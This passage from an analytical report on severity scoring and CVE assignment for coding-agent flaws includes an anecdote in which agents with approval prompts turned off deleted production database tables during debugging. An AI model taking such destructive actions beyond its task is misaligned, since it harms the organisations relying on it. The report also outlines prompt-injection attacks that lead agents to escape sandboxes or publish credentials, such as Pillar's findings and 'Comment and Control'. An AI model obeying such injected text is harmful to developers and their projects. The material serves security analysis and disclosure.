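Both choices lower the score by less in the newer version. Requiring user interaction lowers it by 0.6 instead of a full point, which is still enough to move a flaw from Critical to High. Choosing "local" over "network" lowers it by 0.2, much less than before.

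Analysts are inconsistent about whether to score a flaw as local or network. Under FIRST's user guide for CVSS 3.1, a flaw is local if the user has to download malicious content that a separate program then mishandles, and network if the program that receives the content is itself vulnerable. In the git.exe attack, the developer normally downloads the project with Git and then opens it in Cursor. That sounds local, so the right score would be 7.8, not 8.8. "Network" fits much better when an agent fetches a hostile web page by itself.

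### An attack that works one time in five

A planted program runs every time, but a model may follow a hidden instruction in one session and ignore it in the next. An injection that works one time in five could therefore plausibly be rated either low or high for attack complexity.

Under CVSS version 3.1, high attack complexity means that success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. Whether the model follows the attacker's text is such a condition, and counting it would lower a score of 8.8 to 7.5. But the attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 67% after five attempts, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. An attacker who plants the text in a popular package doesn't need to retry it on the same person, since about a fifth of the agents that read it would follow it.

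Anthropic gives a 4.7% success rate for a single attack attempt against Claude Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after a hundred, but the actual rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. Attempts aren't independent, evidently because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Retrying still helps the attacker a lot, but less than it would if they were.

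In CVSS version 4.0, attack complexity covers the work of getting around security measures and explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. An attack that has to be launched several times before it succeeds belongs under attack requirements instead. FIRST's example is a race condition, in which the attacker has to hit a brief moment when the program is vulnerable. No example involves a model whose behavior varies from day to day.

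A vendor could also argue for a lower score on the grounds that its model's training to resist injections is a security measure, and that getting around it makes the attack complex. This would be consistent only if the vendor also treated a failure of that training as a security failure. The argument is weak if the vendor tells researchers that its model's refusals are not a security boundary.

In practice, analysts don't seem to give much weight to the model's role when they score attack complexity. The record for the DuneSlide folder flaw lists low complexity and no attack requirements, although the attack works only if the model follows the attacker's text. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the NVD vulnerability database, also applies the "high" complexity rating narrowly. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 02/11/2026* (2026)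 lists one flaw that NIST changed from high to low complexity because its analyst had found no race condition, no secret the attacker would need and no need to intercept traffic.

Low complexity seems the better rating when an attacker can retry with little effort and without anyone noticing. If a failed attempt alerts the user or the attacker gets only one chance, high complexity is more accurate.

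### One flaw with scores from 8.0 to 9.9

On 13 February 2026, Cursor announced CVE-2026-26268, a flaw that let a manipulated agent change a project's Git settings so that Git would later run the attacker's program outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed it in version 2.5. According to VPNCentral's *Cursor AI coding agent flaw lets malicious repositories run code*, researchers at the security company Novee discovered the flaw, and just asking the agent to explain a hostile project could trigger it.

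| Scored by | Where the score appears | Score | Attack complexity | Privileges required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Original CVE record | 8.1 | High | High |
| GitHub | NVD | 8.0 | High | High |
| NIST | NVD | 9.9 | Low | Low |

The first score comes from the CVE Program's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026). The other two come from *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) by GCVE, which collects entries from several databases. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists 8.0 in *CVE-2026-26268* (2026).

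The gap between 8.1 and 8.0 is probably a mistake, because both scores use the same inputs. The formula gives 7.94 for those inputs, which rounds up to 8.0. A flaw with high attack complexity, no required privileges and unchanged scope would score 8.1, so perhaps someone revised the inputs and forgot to update the score.

The gap between 8.0 and 9.9 comes from two disagreements, one over attack complexity and one over the privileges required. Changing only attack complexity from high to low would raise the 8.0 to 9.1, and changing only privileges from high to low would raise it to 8.5. Changing both gives 9.9.

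GitHub's choice of high privileges is odd. Under FIRST's guidance, an attack that relies on tricking someone usually requires no privileges, and a stranger who publishes a hostile project has no access to the victim's computer. The description refers to "a malicious agent", and if the agent is the attacker, it has considerable access before the attack begins, which could arguably be called low or high. But GitHub's record for the DuneSlide flaw also describes a malicious agent and lists no privileges.

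An analyst who treated the stranger as the attacker and counted the developer's request as user interaction would choose low attack complexity, no privileges required and user interaction required. If the analyst also kept the changed scope, which FIRST's guide recommends for a sandbox escape, the score would be 9.6. None of the databases lists that score, though it seems to fit the attack at least as well as the published ones.

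All the published scoring inputs list user interaction as "none", probably because Cursor's description says none was required since "Git executes these commands automatically". NVD's *CVE-2026-26995 Detail* notes that NIST's analysts work from public information, so whoever writes the description has some influence over scores that look independent. But in another case, NIST overruled GitHub and changed "none" to "required" because its analyst had identified user interaction (browsing, clicking or opening a file), according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 03/10/2026* (2026).

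Such disagreements are common. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 03/12/2026* (2026) compares GitHub's choices with NIST's across 40 flaws in all kinds of software. The two organizations agreed on 261 of 320 inputs (81.6%) and disagreed on an average of about one and a half per flaw. The Cursor flaw, with two disagreements, is fairly typical.

None of these scores predicts how likely someone is to exploit the flaw. GCVE lists a separate automated estimate of the probability of exploitation in the near future, which was 0.7% on 27 October 2026. Although NIST rates the flaw 9.9, that probability is only slightly above the median for all vulnerabilities with such estimates.

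### Pillar's seven findings

On 20 July 2026, the security firm Pillar Security published a series on escaping the sandboxes of four coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) argues that the agent usually wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file, so the agent rarely had to break its sandbox directly.

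| Product | What went wrong | Outcome listed by Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed anything it did not specifically forbid | Google accepted the report and lowered its severity |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give work to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | An extension ran a Python program that the agent had altered | Fixed, with an advisory |
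| Cursor | Protection for Git's files depended on the folder's name | Fixed in 3.0.0; CVE pending |
| Codex | The agent could run a Git command without approval because its name sounded harmless | Fixed in 0.95.0; high-severity bounty paid; CVE pending |
| Cursor | A project's settings could run commands after the agent's turn | Fixed in 3.0.0, with a CVE |
| Antigravity | The agent could write a task that the editor later ran by itself | Google accepted the report and lowered its severity |

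The Docker finding affected three products because their sandboxes limited only the agent's own commands. Docker runs software in isolated containers, and on a developer's machine it depends on a background service with extensive rights. The sandboxes had no control over what that service did on the agent's behalf.

This finding may have been fixed in only one of the three products, although Pillar lists it as fixed and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* describes it as resolved. Cursor reportedly restricted access to Docker. OpenAI paid a bounty but classed the report as informational, since Codex needs explicit network permission to reach the service. Google considered the behaviour in Gemini CLI documented.

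Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handover between an agent and other programs, so it benefits if customers conclude that sandboxes are not enough. But Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws, and even Google agreed that its two were valid.

### Why did Google lower the severity?

Google placed both Antigravity findings in a category called "Other valid security vulnerabilities" and then downgraded them. According to Pillar's summary, Google downgraded the first because it was difficult to exploit, since it needed "social engineering or trusting a repository with indirect prompt injection". The summary gives difficulty of exploitation as the reason for the second too but doesn't explain it, although Techzine applies the same explanation to both. Google also called the work "of exceptional quality".

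Pillar objects that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk that coding agents create, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Developers constantly open projects, packages and bug reports from strangers. If an attack works whenever a developer opens a hostile project, the difficulty is getting a victim to open it, which attackers have plenty of practice doing.

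Google has a better argument for the first finding than the one it gave. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* (Lisichkin, 2026) lists three conditions for the attack: the user must have turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, turned on the terminal sandbox, and let the agent run commands without asking. Under FIRST's guide, analysts scoring a flaw should assume a vulnerable configuration, but only if it is reasonable, and the guide gives disabling security features as an example of an unreasonable configuration. An analyst could fairly conclude that users who turn off Secure Mode have accepted some of the risk.

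Lisichkin replies that people choose automatic approval once they tire of clicking, and that those who turn on the sandbox believe it protects them. This is persuasive about the sandbox, because users who rely on it have a right to expect it to work even with automatic approval on. But the argument is weaker on severity, because an attack that needs an unusual combination of settings exposes fewer people.

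The argument from settings can't explain the second downgrade, because that attack gets around Secure Mode, as the title of Lisichkin's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7* (2026) indicates. A few months earlier, Google had patched another way around Secure Mode that Pillar reported, which also began with injected text, according to CyberScoop. So the need for an injection hadn't stopped Google from fixing a similar flaw. The Next Web reports that Google patched neither of the two July findings.

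Google's reason also doesn't correspond to "attack complexity" in CVSS, because FIRST excludes anything the user has to do from that input. A developer's decision to trust a repository belongs under user interaction, and lowering both inputs for it would count the same decision twice, turning an 8.8 into a 7.5. Google doesn't claim to have used CVSS, and a reward programme can use any scale it likes. But FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the inputs too, so that others can see where they disagree. An outsider can't tell from the word "downgrade" alone whether Google doubted the attack's reliability, its reach or the damage it could do.

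What would settle the argument is an estimate of how often developers run an agent on hostile material. Neither Google nor Pillar offers one.

### Severity scales made for AI

CVSS is much older than coding agents, and some organisations have designed alternatives. Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI systems and uses it for its own products. For prompt injection, the rating depends mainly on what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. An injection that steals another user's data without a click can be Critical, while one that needs a click is normally Important, the next level down. This is clearer than a formula, but it still leaves open whether a harmless request to an agent counts as an action by the victim.

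The AI Vulnerability Scoring System, an OWASP project, starts from a CVSS score and adds ratings for properties of the agent, such as how independently it acts, which tools it can use and how unpredictable it is. This could help a company compare the same flaw in a product that requires approval before every command and one that never does. It is less useful to a vendor deciding which flaws in its own product to fix first, because the product's autonomy would raise most of the flaws' scores by a similar amount.

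Neither scale seems to have much influence on public reports about coding agents so far. The only scores in the CVE records for the Cursor flaws are CVSS scores. The records also include a short assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA of whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether an attack could be automated. Google used its own reward categories for Antigravity.

### What does a lower rating change?

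The first effect of a severity rating that a researcher notices is the size of the reward. OpenAI paid Pillar at its high-severity rate for the Codex flaw, even though Pillar presents all seven findings as risks that injected text can trigger. A downgrade like Google's normally means a smaller payment. Pillar hasn't published the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much the different ratings affected what it was paid.

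A lower rating can also give everyone more time, because many companies set deadlines for installing patches by severity band. The difference between 8.7 and 9.3 could make an update urgent rather than routine. The same disputes have no effect at other thresholds. The payment card industry's rules, for example, require merchants to show that their systems have no vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or higher, so they still have to fix a flaw that drops from 8.8 to 7.5.

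A score's effect on attention is harder to measure. Security teams receive far more warnings than they can investigate, and sorting by score is an easy way to start. A Critical rating also makes a better headline, which gives researchers a reason to argue that typing a request isn't user interaction and vendors a reason to argue that it is. Pillar's list includes no advisory, CVE or score for the two Antigravity findings, so a team that sorts by score would not see them.

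## What does a CVE do, and who decides whether there is one?

A security team can rank a flaw by its score only if the flaw appears in the databases the team searches, and most of those databases organise their entries by CVE identifier. An identifier is mainly a name. It doesn't prove that the flaw is serious, that a fix exists or that the vendor agrees there is a problem.

The CVE Program has authorised more than 400 organisations, called CNAs, to assign identifiers. They include software vendors, security firms and national response teams. A vendor that is a CNA normally decides first whether a flaw in its own product gets an identifier, but its decision isn't final.

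### What a CVE record contains

Each identifier comes with a public record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, require the record to name an affected product, describe the flaw and link to at least one other public page about it. They recommend naming the fixed version but don't require it, and a severity score is optional.

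The record for Cursor's git.exe flaw, CVE-2026-63093, contains the following:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Affected product | Cursor for Windows, version 3.2.16 |
| Type of flaw | Untrusted search path |
| Severity | 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 |
| Links | Mindgard's disclosure, VulnCheck's advisory and Cursor's home page |
| Credit | Mindgard |
| Added by CISA | A demonstration of the attack exists, attackers can't easily automate it, and success gives them full control |

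Scanners compare records like this one with the software installed on a company's machines. Governments use the records too. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that CISA gave US federal agencies three days to deal with a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint after adding its CVE to a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities*, an online tally, counts 34 CVE records for Claude Code since 2025, none of them in that catalogue.

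### What the rules count as a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as something that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, the vendor of a coding agent can't rule out a vulnerability just by leaving the flaw out of its written threat model. For example, users could reasonably assume that an approval prompt would name the right file, even if no vendor had promised this.

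Several of the more specific rules bear on disputes about agents:

- CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it is insecure, or if it behaves in a surprising way that the vendor hasn't properly documented.
- They may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known.
- They should not count a documented change that an authorised user makes to the settings, such as turning off approval prompts.
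- They should not normally count a way around "inherently imperfect" detection.

The rule on detection would probably exclude an attack that only gets past auto mode's classifier, which Anthropic already says doesn't guarantee security, but it wouldn't exclude a failure in a sandbox, which is supposed to block forbidden actions every time. The rules on documentation favour vendors, but a warning on one page of a manual doesn't make a behaviour "widely known".

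Under the rules, other CNAs should agree when a vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no such rule for when the vendor decides that it doesn't. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the issue by name.

Under the CVE rules, each product that uses a shared specification insecurely gets its own identifier, unless there is no secure way to use the specification, in which case one identifier covers the specification itself. In the dispute over MCP, Claude Code's separate approval prompt for a project's servers suggests that a secure way exists. If so, the identifiers belong to the products that lack such a check. OX Security's complaint about the protocol would be stronger if it could show that no reasonable check is enough.

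### Which agent vendors can assign?

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products (OpenAI, 2025). Google is also a CNA, and the CVE Program names it as a Root, an organisation that recruits other CNAs and settles disputes among them. InventiveHQ's *What are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) and how do they work* lists Microsoft among the vendors that assign CVEs for their own software, and GitHub as a CNA for open-source projects.

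Cursor's flaws have usually received identifiers through GitHub, as Claude Code's did until recently. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 and can assign identifiers for flaws in the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes.

That gives Anthropic more control over the first decision. The rules give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, a "right of first refusal", so a researcher who wants an identifier for a Claude Code flaw now has to ask Anthropic first. In return, Anthropic has to follow the programme's rules. Since August, a CNA has had to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict assigning and publishing it. A vendor that accepted requests only through a bug bounty with a strict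 secrecy clause would lose its right of first refusal.

### What happens when the vendor says no?

The procedure depends on whether the flaw is already public.

| Vendor's answer | Flaw already public | Flaw not yet public |
|---|---|---|
| "This is not a vulnerability" | A Root decides | The requester has to open a dispute |
| "It is one, but we won't assign an identifier" | A Root decides | Another CNA can assign one |
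| No answer | A Root decides after 72 hours | The vendor must answer in a "timely manner", with no fixed limit |

If the Root concludes that there is a vulnerability, it must tell another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal. MITRE is one of the CNAs of last resort that handle such cases. The system is easier on researchers who have already published, which gives researchers an incentive to publish before a fix is available, even though they are expected to wait for one.

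These steps apply only when the vendor is a CNA. The git.exe case was simpler. Mindgard published the flaw on 14 July 2026, and the CVE Program's record shows that VulnCheck reserved the identifier the next day and released the record on 17 July. Cursor was still maintaining that such reports generally fell outside its bug bounty, but VulnCheck didn't need Cursor's agreement. When the CVE Program announced VulnCheck as a CNA, it gave VulnCheck's scope as flaws that the company discovers or receives "that are not in another CNA's scope", which suggests that no other CNA covered this one.

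An outsider can assign a CVE identifier quickly but often doesn't know which versions are safe. The CVE record for the git.exe flaw names only version 3.2.16, the last one Mindgard had tested. One field marks every other version as affected by default, while a separate field for automatic matching lists only 3.2.16. A scanner using the matching field could miss later vulnerable versions, and one using the default could flag releases Cursor has fixed. VulnCheck last updated the record on 28 July, before Cursor publicly named a safe version.

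Identifiers assigned by third parties can also be withdrawn. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a hostile commentary, Phoenix Security reported three command-injection flaws in Claude Code. Anthropic closed the report as Informative, but the flaws got identifiers anyway. One identifier, CVE-2026-35022, became public on 6 April. Its CNA later withdrew it on the grounds that Claude Code's help text includes a warning to use headless mode only in trusted directories. The rules require a CNA to explain a withdrawal, and Vulners, a vulnerability search service, reproduces the explanation.

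Instead of withdrawing a record, a CNA can mark it as "disputed", which keeps the description and adds the reason for the disagreement. That would arguably have been better for users here, since someone who had never read the help text might still want to know about the risk. Withdrawing a record also doesn't remove every copy of it. GCVE's *Claude Code* has an entry from 8 June, ten days after the last update it shows for the record, that marks the product as vulnerable to this flaw.

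### Hosted services and automatic updates

Many coding agents run partly on the developer's machine and partly on the vendor's servers. The CVE Program forbids CNAs from refusing an identifier solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. If the affected product exists only as a hosted service, the record must include a tag for that. The tag matters because users of a hosted service usually have nothing to install.

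The rules make no exception for software that updates itself. They recommend disclosure and an identifier whenever a flaw could do serious damage, or whenever anyone besides the vendor and the CNA has to act on it or assess how much it affects them. With an automatic update, most users don't have to act, but they may still have to assess what happened before the update arrived.

OpenAI has a narrower policy. It generally assigns CVE identifiers for software it distributes but not for problems on its servers, and only if the flaw is exploitable and important. It excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations, "defense-in-depth" fixes and informational findings. It also excludes flaws found through the company's standard internal security work, so a serious flaw that its own engineers find first may never get an identifier. If a flaw is public, a policy like this counts as refusing in advance to assign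 an identifier, and a Root can then decide whether to assign one.

The rules also set no deadline for publishing a record after a fix. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI published a record for the flaw on 5 June 2026 and lists the fixed version as 1.2025.288.15. The "2025.288" appears to mean the 288th day of 2025, in which case OpenAI built the fix in mid-October and told the public almost eight months later.

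### The Claude Code network filter

Some fixed flaws never get a CVE record. Claude Code's sandbox sends outgoing connections through a filter that should block every server except those the user has allowed. Two flaws in this filter became public, and Anthropic handled them differently.

One flaw affected users who allowed no servers, because the filter treated the empty list as permission to connect anywhere. The other flaw affected users who allowed only certain domains. An attacker could write a server's name so that the filter read it as an approved address while the operating system connected to the attacker's server.

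| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | The sandbox becomes generally available |
| 26 November 2025 | Anthropic fixes the empty-list flaw in Claude Code |
| 27 March 2026 | Anthropic puts a fix for the server-name flaw in a public code repository |
| 31 March 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.88 ships with that fix |
| 3 April 2026 | Aonan Guan reports the server-name flaw through HackerOne |
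| 20 May 2026 | The Register publishes Guan's criticism |
| 21 May 2026 | Thailand's national response team warns users |

The March and April dates come from Anthropic's reply in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The company thanked Guan but said its own security team had found and fixed the flaw before he reported it, and it closed his report as a duplicate. Guan objected that Anthropic had neither assigned a CVE nor mentioned the flaw in its release notes.

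Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's reply is about who found the flaw first and Guan's complaint is about what users were told afterwards. If the dates are right, "duplicate" is a fair label for the report and Guan had no strong claim to a reward. But users were exposed to the flaw for more than five months, whoever found it first. Guan leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, according to the Register article *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026). So he has a less obvious commercial interest in the dispute than researchers whose employers sell protection for coding agents, though he still benefits from the publicity.

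Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90 in April instead of 2.1.88. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code in 2.1.88. If Anthropic withdrew that version because of the leak, some users would have received the fix only in a later one, which might explain the difference.

The empty-list flaw did get a CVE, but for sandbox-runtime, the library that contains the filter. GitLab's copy of the notice, *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), doesn't mention Claude Code. Guan called sandbox-runtime "a library most Claude Code users do not know exists by name", and said that a team relying on the setting had no way to learn that its sandbox had effectively been off for five weeks.

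He is right about the notice, but a separate CVE for Claude Code would have broken the CVE Program's rules, which require products that share the same vulnerable code to share one identifier. Anthropic could have listed Claude Code as an affected product in the library's CVE record, or published an advisory for Claude Code that pointed to that CVE. The programme has recognised the broader problem. Its *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot, launched on 1 April, that lets vendors explore ways to add information about their own products to a record about someone else's component.

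The server-name flaw had no CVE for either the library or the product when Guan went public. The rules on assignment didn't bind Anthropic in April, because it wasn't yet a CNA, but it could have asked GitHub for an identifier, as it had for many other flaws. Two months earlier, it had published one for a similar flaw with a severity score of 7.1. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) describes how Claude Code's web-fetching tool checked for trusted domains incorrectly and could be made to contact an attacker's server without asking the user. The tally includes 34 records for Claude Code, so Anthropic clearly doesn't have a general policy of silence, which makes its silence about a sandbox failure harder to understand.

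### Is there a good case for silent fixes?

The best argument for a silent fix is that an advisory also informs attackers. Some users always update late, and a precise description of the flaw helps attackers exploit it in the meantime. Callahan writes that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure. That figure presumably covers only the flaws that attackers exploit at all, since they ignore most of the tens of thousands published each year, but it still shows how quickly some attackers move.

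This argument doesn't help Anthropic much in the server-name case. The company put the fix in a public repository four days before shipping it in Claude Code, so an attacker watching the repository could have studied the fix before users could install it. Attackers can also compare two releases of a program to see what changed. Silence works best against attackers who aren't looking very hard, and it also keeps users from learning about the flaw.

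An advisory is useful to people who don't update automatically, even if most users don't need one because they get the new version within days. Some companies pin their software, meaning that they keep one approved version until somebody has a reason to change it. Build pipelines often do the same so that results stay consistent. These users tend to look for a CVE or a security note when they decide what to update. If the vendor fixes a flaw without publishing either, their caution about changes may leave them running the vulnerable version for months.

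An update also can't recover stolen data. Suppose a company let Claude Code work with a production password in January, relying on the sandbox to keep it away from unapproved servers. Updating in April would fix the flaw, but the company would still need to know that the flaw existed in January so it could search its network logs for unfamiliar servers and replace the password. A notice with the affected versions and dates would be enough. Without one, the company has no reason to look, and its old logs may be gone by the time a researcher publishes.

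How urgent this is depends on whether something hostile was running inside the sandbox. To steal anything, an attacker needs both the filter failure and a way in, such as a prompt injection. Guan published no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. Many users would have checked their logs and found nothing, but the protection that failed is one Anthropic recommends for cases where an injection succeeds.

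The volume of CVEs is a more practical objection. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 CVEs for 2025 and quotes a forecast of 70,135 for 2026. If vendors published a record for every weakness they fixed, security teams would have even more records to filter out. That is a good reason to leave out minor hardening work, but it doesn't justify leaving out a flaw that lets an attacker get data out of a sandbox.

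Another, less respectable reason for vendors to stay silent is that a product with 34 published CVEs can look less safe than one with three, even if its maker simply looks harder for flaws and reports them more honestly. Buyers who compare products by CVE count can therefore penalize a vendor for finding and disclosing more flaws.

The sensible compromise is to ship the fix quietly and explain it a few weeks later, when most users have updated. Anthropic already does something similar when it reports flaws in other people's software, publishing the details after a set period. It reported on its disclosure dashboard in November that it had told 680 open-source projects about 5,087 vulnerabilities. It could have treated its own server-name flaw the same way. Instead, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) reached users seven weeks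 after the fix and relied on an outside researcher's disclosure.

### Identifiers for prompt injection

Some flaws also get CVEs although the largest vendors would probably not call them vulnerabilities. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that audits coding agents automatically. It maps how an agent's parts connect, searches for ways that text an outsider can control could reach a dangerous operation, and then runs the agent to see whether the attack works. The tool took about 40 minutes per agent and found 44 flaws in five open-source agents. Human experts confirmed the flaws, and twelve have CVEs: five in Roo-Code, four in Aider and three in MetaGPT.

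A few of the twelve are conventional bugs. One Roo-Code flaw lets a patch change files outside the workspace, and another sends a login code over an unencrypted connection. But at least six are essentially prompt injections. In one, Roo-Code follows instructions hidden in a project's README file, and in another it follows instructions in text returned by a hostile MCP server. Lv and colleagues say the MCP flaw breaks the separation between a tool's output and trusted instructions.

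If David C is right, no language model fully provides that separation, so Roo-Code's developers can't restore it with a patch. They could limit what the agent does after reading hostile text, but then the flaw they fixed would be the missing limit, not the missing separation. Given Google's known-issues page for Antigravity and GitHub's rules for its MCP server, a researcher who took one of these six reports to either company might well not have received a CVE identifier.

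Two other identifiers are even more debatable, because the harmful input comes from the user's own request. In MetaGPT, for instance, a user can ask the agent to read a file outside the workspace, but on a personal laptop the user could open that file directly. The request makes sense as an attack only when several people share one installation, a situation Lv and colleagues allow for.

The twelve identifiers aren't necessarily mistakes. Under the rules, CNAs should lean towards assigning a CVE when a case is unclear, and a company that uses Roo-Code may be glad of the warning. But CVE counts are an unreliable way to compare agents. Roo-Code now has several CVEs for behaviour that other agents share to some degree, and a buyer who sees them might switch to a product whose vendor never issued any.

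### Risks that no CVE can describe

Components that each work as documented can still be dangerous in combination. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team in which three developers had turned off their agents' approval prompts. Their machines also held credentials for the company's production database. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The developers had just made these temporary tables and meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything.

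The outcome was lucky, because no control in the setup distinguished a scratch table from the customer records. No vendor had a bug to fix. The developers had deliberately changed a documented setting, which should not count as a vulnerability under the CVE rules, and someone at the company had given them the credentials.

Salomon and colleagues propose calling such a setup an "agentic posture vulnerability" and recording it much as a company records an unpatched flaw. It has to meet four conditions:

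1. The setup lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to work that people normally ask the agent to do.
3. The agent can cause a serious effect.
4. That effect goes beyond what the agent was authorised to do, lacks a required check beforehand, or would leave too little evidence for anyone to reconstruct what happened.

The record would list the agents and credentials involved, an owner, the required change and proof that someone had made it. For the database team, the suggested remedy is read-only access by default, with extra approval before an agent changes the structure of a production database. An alert for the deletion command alone would miss the many other ways the same agent could do damage with the same credentials.

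The three work for Bluebear Security, which has an interest in companies adopting a new category of risk, and they offer one anonymised story without claiming to know how common the problem is. They also concede that excessive permissions are an old problem with established names, so a company that already reviews who can reach its production database may not need another term. The useful part is the fourth condition, which concerns whether the agent's powers fit its task. An ordinary permissions review would show that a developer is allowed to delete tables, but not that an agent using the developer's account can decide to do so while looking for a bug.

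These records would also stay inside the company that wrote them. A CVE warns everyone who runs the same version, but a dangerous combination of settings and credentials is specific to one organisation, and no outside CNA can find it or give it a number.

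## What changes when the agent runs with no one to approve its actions?

The developers in Bluebear Security's story had turned off their agents' approval prompts themselves. Many projects now include a coding agent in their build pipeline, a service that automatically runs routine jobs such as testing every proposed change. The agent runs there in headless mode, with nobody present to answer a prompt, so its permissions have to be set before it starts.

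### How an agent gets into a pipeline

To use GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, the owner of a repository adds a workflow, a file that lists which events start a job and what the job does. An event could be someone opening an issue (a bug report or request), commenting on it, or submitting a pull request (a proposed change to the code). When such an event occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, to do the job. If the job includes an agent, the owner also writes its prompt, for example asking it to label a new issue.

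On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue. The security firm Aikido warns about workflows that insert text from outside users directly into the agent's prompt. Such text also reaches the model alongside the owner's instructions if the agent fetches the issue with a tool.

The credentials on the runner matter far more than the runner itself, which GitHub normally discards after the job. The agent needs an API key to use its model, and usually a token to post comments or change code. RyotaK (2026) reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's GitHub app could by default read and write a repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. An attacker who stole the app's token could add malicious code to the project and so reach its users.

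By default, Anthropic let only people with write access to a repository start Claude Code there. But the check let every automated account through, on the assumption that the repository's owner had installed it, even though a stranger's automated account can also open an issue on a public project. RyotaK of the security firm GMO Flatt Security reported this flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. The exposed repositories included the one from which Anthropic distributes the workflow software, so an attacker could have altered that software for every project that used it.

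### What is left of the argument from consent?

When an agent runs on a laptop, a vendor can cite the user's approval, but in headless mode even the single question shown in TrustFall doesn't appear. The owner configures the workflow once, perhaps months before an attacker writes the issue, so the owner can't have approved its text.

A vendor can still say that the owner agreed to the general arrangement of letting an agent read strangers' text while holding the project's credentials. This argument is good if the owner understood the arrangement and chose it anyway, but much weaker if the owner accepted the vendor's default settings or copied the vendor's example, because then the vendor largely made the choice.

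### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Aonan Guan, who also reported the flaw in Claude Code's network filter, published an attack he called "Comment and Control". He worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The name plays on "command and control", the usual term for the channel through which an attacker directs hacked machines. In this attack, the channel is GitHub. The attacker writes instructions in an issue or pull request, and the agent publishes the stolen credentials on the same site.

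Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), gives each vendor's response.

| Product | Location of the attacker's text | Reward | Vendor's explanation | Change Guan reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | $100 | "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | One command blocked; security advice added to the documentation |
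| Gemini CLI Action | An issue and its comments | $1,337 | None quoted | None described |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | A hidden part of an issue | $500 | "a previously identified architectural limitation" | None yet; GitHub was exploring further restrictions |

None of the three flaws received a CVE, according to SecurityV0's *The Incident* (2026), and Guan doesn't mention an advisory from any of the vendors.

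Anthropic rated the flaw Guan reported 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 for it, the same amount its current rules offer for a report that leads it to document a risk. It rated RyotaK's reports lower, at 7.8, but paid $4,800 for them, including a bonus. Anthropic probably paid more because RyotaK got past a permission check it had promised. In its view, the product Guan defeated promised no such protection.

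The position that a security review tool isn't designed to withstand hostile text in the code it reviews is awkward, but defensible if a team uses the tool only on its own members' work. GitHub also withholds secrets by default when a pull request comes from a fork, the separate copy of a project in which outsiders normally prepare their changes. A stranger could therefore steal the credentials only if the repository's owner had overridden that default. Guan says some owners have done so, but doesn't estimate how many. Anthropic added its security advice only after his report, so earlier users may not have known about the limitation.

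Anthropic made a narrow technical change that blocked a command. Guan points out that an agent could still get the same information without that command. He recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of listing every dangerous one.

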